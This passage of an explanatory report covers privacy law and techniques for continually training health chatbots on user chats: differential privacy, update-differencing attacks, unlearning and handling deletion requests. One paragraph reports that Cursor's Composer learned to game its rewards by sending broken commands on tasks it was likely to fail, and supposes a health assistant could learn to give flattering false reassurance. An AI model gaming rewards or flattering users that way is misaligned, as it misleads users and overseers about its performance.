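| Ramesh and colleagues, correct claims about AI topics | 8 | 31.6% | 37.7% |
| *Fed-XLM-R*, mental health messages | 1 | 88.3% | 92.0% |

A model trained with the noise that differential privacy adds can still learn to sort messages into a few groups well, but it learns new facts poorly. Before any fine-tuning, 32.9% of GPT-J's claims were correct, and private fine-tuning at an ε of 8 brought no measurable gain on the new topics, though it also did not significantly damage what the model already knew. A hospital could therefore train its assistant on medical textbooks without noise, and use differential privacy only when training it on patients'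 messages to learn how they phrase their questions.

Developers can easily miss the damage differential privacy does to a model's accuracy. With differential privacy, GPT-J often scored better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, while making more factual errors. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* warns that in health care even a modest loss of performance can make a system unsafe to use.

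Dufour and Duncan got their best result at a privacy budget (ε) of 6 by training two larger models with differential privacy, each on half the budget, and then training a small model to learn from them. This took 49 hours on one graphics card, compared with three hours without differential privacy. The models' scores may be low partly because they processed only about 17% of each summary. The models trained with differential privacy did worse on rarer diagnoses, so the drop in performance may affect patients with unusual conditions more.

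The evidence on memorisation is encouraging but limited. Google prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and found no case where it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. The other Gemma models all showed some memorisation. In Dufour and Duncan's membership tests, attackers did no better than chance against the protected models (AUC about 0.5), but the attack was weak even without protection (AUC 0.57).

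In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries. The input contained names that the models did not have to output. Differential privacy cut one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, the most of the four methods compared, but its results varied widely between runs. Training the finished model to withhold names took less computation and was more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee protection against attacks the researchers did not try.

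### What the two laws give in return

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR sets a maximum ε, and neither treats differential privacy as permission to train. The training run still uses the original chats, as does software that only counts topics, so both need the same permissions as they would without differential privacy. Differential privacy helps later, when someone has to decide whether the finished model still contains identifiable information.

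An expert assessing re-identification risk under HIPAA could include ε in the documented evidence. An ε of 1 covering all of one patient's data would be strong evidence, because it limits what any recipient could learn from that patient's inclusion. The expert would also have to account for every other model and statistic the hospital releases from the same data. An ε of 8 covering a single note is very weak evidence by itself, so the expert would have to rely on attack tests. *DP-CARE*, which describes a classifier for mental health posts, gives 1 to 8 as the usual range in health research. That range is a convention among researchers, chosen partly because accuracy often drops sharply below it.

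The argument for anonymity is more direct under the GDPR. Differential privacy limits how much results can differ with and without a person's records, which is the comparison in the EDPB's draft guidelines. It does so for every record at once, so the company does not have to retrain the model without each person in turn. The EDPB also gives the example of an attack that correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot show which employee's salary it got right, and does not count this as a successful inference. A small ε leaves an attacker in a similar position.

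The guidelines do not endorse differential privacy. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, points out that they do not explain when to use it or offer a ready-made way to assure regulators about AI training. A guarantee for a single chat also does not meet the EDPB's requirement that the data be anonymous for every person, including Daniel. Google's VaultGemma team warns that protection during fine-tuning does not cover personal data the model memorised earlier.

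Critics object that the values of ε in common use are too high to mean much. Supporters can answer that real attacks succeed far less often than the formula allows, and that the attacks in Dufour and Duncan's tests performed close to chance at every ε they tried. But this defence relies on the tests rather than the formula, and Dufour and Duncan tried only one kind of attack. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) describes the practical protection for language models as still unclear. Training with a high ε is best used in addition to de-identifying the text and running attack tests.

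The harder objection is that noise could endanger patients. If it makes the assistant give Daniel's sibling a wrong answer about the seizure medicine, the harm could be much worse than a small chance that the model reveals Daniel's treatment. A developer can avoid much of this conflict by using its privacy budget for statistics, where Google achieved an ε of 0.04, and having pharmacists write the training examples.

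## Updating a model repeatedly while honouring withdrawal and deletion

A privacy limit or legal permission that is enough for one training run may not be enough when the developer trains again the next day. If the developer updates a model frequently, one person's data can influence many versions, and the person may object only after some of them are in use.

### Products that learn from live use

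The best-documented examples of updating a model repeatedly come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In 2025, Cursor described training Tab on the suggestions users accept or reject and releasing new versions throughout the day. It said most other providers released a new model every few months.

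In 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that writes code. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle takes about five hours. It collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, then tests and releases the result. In a live comparison, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

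Composer also learned from its rewards to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model sent an invalid command. A health assistant could similarly learn to give a confident "yes", because Daniel's sibling might be happier with that than with advice to call the oncologist.

The same method could work for any chatbot whose users react to its replies. On a five-hour cycle, if the sibling deleted the message about Daniel a day after sending it, the company could already have released four new versions, each built on weights that the message had helped to change.

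### Each update is a new use

A company's permission has to be valid on the day of each training run. If a patient's HIPAA authorisation expires on 31 December, the hospital can't rely on it for a run in January, even if all the chats took place before then. The minimum necessary requirement also applies to each run. A hospital that has used a chat in 30 updates would have to explain what another pass adds, especially since repetition increases memorisation.

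Privacy notices go out of date as well. Suppose a company tells users in January that it uses ratings to improve the tone of replies, then decides in June to train on whole conversations to improve medical answers. Article 13(3) of the GDPR requires it to tell users about the new purpose before it starts. The consent users gave in January wouldn't cover that purpose, so the company has to know which wording each person saw. Users are unlikely to notice such changes themselves. King and colleagues found that OpenAI's rules on chat data were spread over at least six documents.

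Fast updates also leave almost no room for the delay between collection and training that the EDPB (2024) suggests as a safeguard. But Jackson and colleagues want to train on data from the model version they are updating, because older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour too far.

Delaying training on health conversations by a month would rarely matter for medical answers. A company could hold those conversations back and keep its fast cycle for the rest, but it would then have to detect health information within hours.

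### What two versions reveal together

Someone who can compare a model before and after an update can learn more than from either version alone, because much of the difference comes from the new data. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, measured this with a differential score. For an old model M and an updated model M′, the score of a text is:

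score = Σ [M′(token t | all tokens before t) − M(token t | all tokens before t)]

A high score means the update made the text more likely. A variant divides each difference by the old probability, which helps find rare details. Suppose the old model gives "Millbrook" a probability of 0.00001 after "starts chemo at the hospital in", and the new model gives it 0.004. Neither model is likely to write the town's name, but the name has become 400 times more likely, so it would stand out.

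In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 messages added from a newsgroup about Middle East politics. A search that compared the two models, starting from the word "Turkey", ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. The same search on the updated model alone did not rank it in the top 10,000.

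Adding harmless data to the same update did not reliably hide the sensitive data. Returning only some of the model's predictions worked better. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also pointed out that deletion can expose the data it is meant to protect. If a company retrains without Daniel's message, someone who still has the old version can compare the two models to find traces of the message.

Those models were small by today's standards. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, compared modern chat models of up to 32 billion weights with the models from which developers had fine-tuned them. At each step they chose the next token using:

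adjusted score = (1 + β) × log p(fine-tuned model) − β × log p(original model)

With β set to 1, this strongly favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The researchers left out the markers that normally frame a conversation and began with almost nothing, such as the word "The", so an attacker would not need to know the subject. They tested 20 fine-tuned models, each of which had learned a set of invented facts, and recovered several specific details, such as names or numbers, from 16 of them. The attack took 17 seconds on average and needed only the models' output probabilities.

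It also found Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an expert nobody had meant to teach the models about. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her, and she appeared in roughly a quarter to a half of the documents on four of the five subjects. The attack could likewise reveal the name of a real oncologist who is mentioned repeatedly in a hospital's portal chats. It is much less likely to reveal Daniel's name, which appears once, because it works best on what many documents have in common.

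An attacker can sometimes work out the general subject of the training data too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity reveals the subject of its fine-tuning even when the model is processing unrelated text. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) correctly identified the subject of six of eight add-ons trained on medical data. But the categories were broad, such as medicine and mathematics, so the result is weak evidence that an attacker could tell an epilepsy clinic's add-on from a cancer ward's.

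Membership tests also work better when an attacker has several versions of a model. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) set out the problem for an attacker who can query every version, including when the developer trains each one only on new data. In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) derived the best possible attack for a simple case in which an organisation repeatedly publishes an average. All the useful evidence was in the releases just before and just after a person's data was added. Later updates don't hide the person from an attacker who has both, but in the final release alone, everyone else's data dilutes the signal.

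Knowing the date therefore helps an attacker. A colleague who knows that Daniel's family learned of his treatment in late February would know which versions of the model to compare. Michel and colleagues also tested attacks on trained models, including an image classifier, but the size of the effect on a chatbot updated daily remains uncertain.

### Adding up the privacy budget

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn even from seeing every version of a model, but the privacy losses accumulate across updates. Suppose a company updates its model every day with an ε of 0.1 for each user, and one user's chats are in all 365 updates. Adding the daily values gives a total ε of 36.5 for the year.

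Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010 that the total can be smaller if the developer accepts a slightly larger δ. Under their advanced composition theorem, for k updates and an added allowance δ′:

total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With 365 updates and a δ′ of one in a million, ln(1/δ′) is about 13.8. The first term is about 10.0 and the second about 3.8, for a total of roughly 13.9. The total δ is 365 times the δ of each update, plus δ′.

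The total grows more slowly than simple addition suggests because each update's privacy loss is partly random. Some updates happen to make the user's presence look more likely and others less likely, so they partly cancel out. With few updates, however, simple addition gives the better bound:

| Updates that include the user | Simple addition | Advanced composition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (monthly) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
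| 52 (weekly) | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 365 (daily) | 36.5 | 13.9 |

At an ε of 13.9, e^ε is more than a million, so the guarantee no longer rules out much. After a second year of daily updates, the total would be about 21.9. To keep one year's total at 2, the company would have to cut the daily ε to about 0.019, which takes roughly five times as much noise. An accountant program that tracks the actual noise usually gives a lower total than either formula, but the total still grows with each update.

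Limiting how many updates can include any one user is more effective. With a limit of ten a year, the total is at most 1.0 by simple addition. Later updates that don't use the person's chats add nothing, since they only process a model that is already protected. If the company trains on the message about Daniel only once, its contribution stays at 0.1. Many continual learning methods reuse old examples so that the model does not forget them, and each reuse would add to the total.

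Developers can check whether training meets its stated ε by planting canaries in one update and then trying to detect them. Michel and colleagues use the fact that, apart from δ, the detection rate can't exceed e^ε times the false alarm rate. At an ε of 0.1, a test with 5% false alarms can detect at most about 5.5% of the canaries. If it detects 60%, the true ε is at least ln(0.60 / 0.05), or about 2.5, and the training software probably has a bug. With few canaries, the developer must allow for chance.

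### Rights to withdraw, object and delete

| Right or duty | When it applies | What it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawing consent (GDPR Article 7) | The company relies on consent | Further training, although earlier training remains lawful |
| Objecting (GDPR Article 21) | The company relies on legitimate interest | Training, unless the company has compelling grounds to continue |
| Erasure (GDPR Article 17) | Any of six grounds, such as unlawful processing | Keeping the data, unless one of five exceptions applies |
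| Revoking an authorisation (HIPAA, section 164.508(b)(5)) | The patient signed an authorisation | New uses, except where the hospital has already relied on it |
| Return or destruction (HIPAA, section 164.504(e)) | A vendor's contract ends | Keeping PHI, where returning or destroying it is feasible |

Daniel can't withdraw consent he never gave, but he may have two grounds for erasure under the GDPR. He can object to the training, or argue that the company had no Article 9 exception for his health data. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, gives almost exactly this second example, in which a person tells a company that it holds sensitive data about them without an exception. The company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

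Many organisations struggle with erasure even in ordinary databases. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered a questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) rates their overall compliance as average. Some had no documented procedure or had trouble deleting data from back-ups, while others used weak anonymisation in place of deletion. A company that can't delete a chat from its back-ups is unlikely to be able to remove it from a model.

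HIPAA gives patients less control. If a hospital trains its assistant as part of health care operations, Daniel has no authorisation to revoke and no general right to deletion. If he did sign one, revoking it would not undo training runs the hospital has already finished. HHS has interpreted the reliance exception for research to mean that, after a revocation, researchers may keep using information they already have as far as necessary to protect the integrity of the study. That could justify keeping a model for a study already under way, but it is a poor argument for including the same chat in next week's update.

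When a vendor's contract ends, it must return or destroy the PHI it still holds in any form and keep no copies. If this is not feasible, it must continue protecting the information and may use it only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. Continuing to sell a model to forty hospitals is hard to describe as such a purpose, even if the vendor cannot extract one hospital's chats from it. A model tuned for one hospital is simpler, because the vendor can hand over the weights and delete its copy.

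### Whether these rights reach the weights

Hamburg's data protection authority has argued that a model's weights contain no personal data, in which case there would be nothing in them to erase. The CNIL follows the EDPB's stricter view and says that people can exercise their rights over the training data and over any model that is not anonymous. The academic position paper *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that the right to erasure covers personal data inside a model.

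The disagreement is mostly about what a company has to do when erasure is difficult. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure against the cost and feasibility of the remedy. In *AI and GDPR*, it accepts that cost or technical impossibility can justify refusing a request, and that companies may sometimes need flexible deadlines.

A company can also show that it can't find a particular person in its model. The person may then provide more information, such as prompts that make the model reveal their data. Daniel would struggle to do this because he has never seen the chat. The CNIL recommends that a company tell the person if it can't rule out memorisation.

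Critics consider these rights weak once a model has been trained. The commentary on ztfr.eu calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training, because a company has no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. The position paper similarly concludes that methods for removing data are not ready for use and that developers can't simply add them to existing systems.

The CNIL's balancing test is sensible for a model that took months to train on public web pages, but it gives much less help to a company that fine-tunes on health chats every day. That company has a weak case for calling retraining disproportionate, because the data are very sensitive, it chose to retrain constantly, and it could have planned for deletion from the start. The EDPB accepts that an authority may order a company that never had a lawful ground to erase the dataset or even the model, and the FTC has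 obtained similar orders in the United States.

### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

The surest way to remove a chat is to return to a version of the model saved before the chat entered training (a clean checkpoint) and repeat the later updates without it. In *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), Abdullah X did this with models of up to about 2.8 billion weights, and every weight matched the result of a separate run without the deleted data. In another test, X removed 400 of 4,000 examples from a fine-tuning set for a smaller Llama model.

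To show that a retrained model is exactly what it would have been without a deleted chat, the developer has to start keeping records before the original run. X recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate of every step, which took only 32 bytes for each small batch plus a list of example identifiers. Each run used a single graphics card and a fixed software setup. Without such records, the developer can still retrain from a checkpoint saved before the chat was used, but can't show that the result is an exact match.

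The amount of training a company must repeat depends on where the earliest deleted chat appears in the run. If deletion requests concern chats at random points, a company with one request repeats half of the run on average. With nine requests, the earliest chat is on average a tenth of the way through, so the company repeats 90%. With 99 requests, it repeats 99%.

Retraining also requires all the other chats used in the repeated updates. A company that deletes its training chats after 30 days can't repeat an update from 60 days ago, but keeping them for years creates a larger log that someone could breach or a court could demand.

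Rebuilding the model regularly reduces both problems. Once a month, the company takes a base model that was never trained on users' chats, fine-tunes it on the conversations it may still use, and replaces the live model. It can keep making daily updates between rebuilds. A withdrawn chat's influence is then gone from the live weights within about a month, and the company doesn't have to reproduce old updates exactly. The CNIL also supports periodic retraining that handles many requests at once, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Developers may contractually require customers to use only up-to-date versions.

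A monthly rebuild works for fine-tuning, where the base model has not been trained on chats. If the original training of a very large model included chats, rebuilding it every month would be far too expensive, so the company should keep health chats out of that stage.

### Sharded training

In sharded training, the developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. To delete a chat, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With 20 parts, that is one-twentieth of the work of retraining them all. But 60 requests spread at random would affect about 19 of the 20 parts, so handling requests in large batches removes most of the saving.

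Running 20 full language models for every reply would also take a lot of compute. A version that needs less uses one shared base model and a small add-on for each part. X cites two systems of this kind, which isolate data in separate add-ons or separate prompts.

A vendor that serves hospitals would naturally keep a separate add-on for each one. When a hospital leaves, the vendor deletes that hospital's add-on, which makes it feasible to meet the contract's duty to return or destroy data.

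### Unlearning and how often the data come back

Unlearning methods are meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. A common approach reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the text to forget, while a second loss term helps keep the model's behaviour on other text the same. This takes far less computation than retraining, but the information may remain in the model even if it no longer appears in the outputs.

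Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether personal details could be recovered from a model after unlearning. They fine-tuned a model to memorise the birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods to some of these details. After one method, the model answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then considered only letters and digits and chose the least likely one at each step. This recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes.

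The attack works because unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, where their position revealed them. It needs full access to the model's probabilities and knowledge of the format, and 97% was the highest rate. It might work less well on a story about a brother's chemotherapy than on a six-character code. But the researchers describe their attack as simple, so a determined attacker might recover more.

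Some attacks can recover supposedly forgotten knowledge with only a prompt. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising the right keywords in a question brought back, on average, between 30.7% and 54.4% of that knowledge across six unlearning methods. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that information about the forgotten data could still be read from a model's internal representations. Models that retained more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct the data.

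*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports better results with a method that held up when the researchers retrained the model on some of the forgotten topics. After 200 further training steps, the model answered 3 of 60 questions on the other forgotten topics, and after 1,000 steps it answered 9. A rival method designed to resist this kind of relearning did much worse. But the forgotten material was general knowledge about public topics, so the test doesn't show that the method would work on private details.

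Relearning is a particular problem in continual learning because every update trains the model further on related conversations. Even without an attacker, a daily update on cancer questions might restore something the company had unlearned the week before. A company that relies on unlearning should therefore repeat its tests after each update. Unlearning is best used as a temporary measure until the next rebuild.

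Differential privacy can reduce the need for unlearning. If the company used the message about Daniel in one update with an ε of 0.1, the model is already almost indistinguishable from one trained without it. Neither the EDPB's opinion nor the CNIL's recommendations treats differential privacy as a substitute for erasure, but it would be good evidence that the remaining risk is small.

### Output filters

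A company can add an output filter in a day, and the EDPB lists filters among the measures that reduce risk, but filters give no protection once the model's weights are public.

A filter aimed at particular people has to store their details, so general rules against producing personal data are better, and PPC Land reports that the CNIL prefers them. A rule against giving any private individual's treatment details would cover Daniel without storing his name. The rule might still miss a description such as "the young man from Millbrook who has seizures". Because of such gaps, filters are useful as a stopgap while a company prepares to rebuild the model, or as a last resort when retraining is disproportionate.

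### A procedure for recurring training

The procedure below is a synthesis of the legal duties and the technical evidence. No regulator requires it in this form.

1. Tag every conversation when it arrives. The tags should record the legal ground, the version of the notice or consent, any expiry date, the client hospital, and whether the chat contains health information about the user or someone else. A chat without complete tags stays out of training.
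2. Set a cut-off before each run. For example, the company could admit only chats that are at least 30 days old, and check withdrawals, objections and deletions again just before training starts. It should remove anyone who has reached the yearly limit on updates.
3. Test the new version against the old ones. The company should plant new canaries in each update and compare the candidate with the version it would replace. It should also check whether details from real training chats have become more likely than similar details from chats it left out.
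4. Record the lineage of each version, meaning the model it came from and the data that changed it. The record should include the chat identifiers, the filter version, the ε spent, the test results and everyone who received the model.
5. Decide in advance what reopens the impact assessment. Examples are moving from monthly to daily updates, training on uploaded files, changing the legal ground, publishing the weights, or finding a leak.

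*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that weak canaries miss leaks that stronger ones reveal, and that a good average score can hide a serious leak of a few records. For health chats, a random nine-digit number is therefore not enough as a canary in step 3. The company should also plant invented messages with rare combinations of ordinary details, and check the worst results as well as the average.

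A year of lineage records takes only about 292 megabytes, assuming daily updates with 50,000 chats each and a 16-byte identifier per chat. The records create their own privacy problem because they connect people to training runs. The CNIL notes that a company does not have to keep identifying data solely so that people can exercise their rights. A reasonable compromise is to use random identifiers, store the link to accounts separately, and delete that link along with the chat.

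### Daniel's deletion request

Suppose the German consumer chatbot company follows this procedure, updates its model daily and rebuilds it on the first of each month. Daniel's sibling sends the question on 20 February. The detector should flag it as health information about another identifiable person and keep it out of training. If it does, Daniel's request involves only the log, the back-ups and any saved memory.

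Now suppose the detector misses the chat. It is 30 days old on 22 March and enters that day's update. Daniel hears about it from his sibling and, on 14 April, asks the company to delete his data. By then, 24 versions have been trained on the chat or inherited its effects.

Daniel has no account, so the company asks for enough detail to find the chat, such as his sibling's email address and the approximate date. It may use this information only to handle the request. It shouldn't show Daniel the rest of his sibling's conversations.

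After finding the message, the company deletes it from the log and the training set, along with any memory made from it. It also adds the chat's random identifier to a block list, so that restoring an old back-up doesn't bring the chat back into training. The back-up copies expire on their normal schedule, which should be short.

According to the lineage record, the version of 21 March was the last one trained without the chat. The company gives that version and the live one the words "My brother, 34, starts chemo at the hospital in" and compares how likely each is to continue with "Millbrook". It repeats this with other fragments and with similar messages that it never used in training. If the live model is clearly more likely to reveal the details, the company should return to the 21 March version immediately, since losing 24 days of updates does little harm to a health assistant.

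If the test finds nothing, the company can reasonably keep the live model running with a general filter until 1 May, when it rebuilds the model without the chat. It then deletes the 40 versions from 22 March to 30 April, because keeping them would preserve Daniel's data and let anyone with access compare them with the new model. If a German hospital runs a copy of one of those versions, Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires the company to tell the hospital about the erasure, and the hospital should switch to the new model.

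The company has until 14 May to reply. It should tell Daniel what it deleted, that the chat was used in training, what the tests found and when the rebuilt model replaced the old one. It should also reopen the impact assessment, because the detector that missed this message may have missed others about relatives.

The Ohio hospital could refuse a similar request about its portal. If it agreed, the same tags and lineage records would let the vendor carry it out. With the consumer chatbot in Ohio, Daniel's sibling can delete the chat, but Daniel himself would depend mostly on what the company has promised. A company that has built the procedure for Germany could offer it to him at little extra cost.
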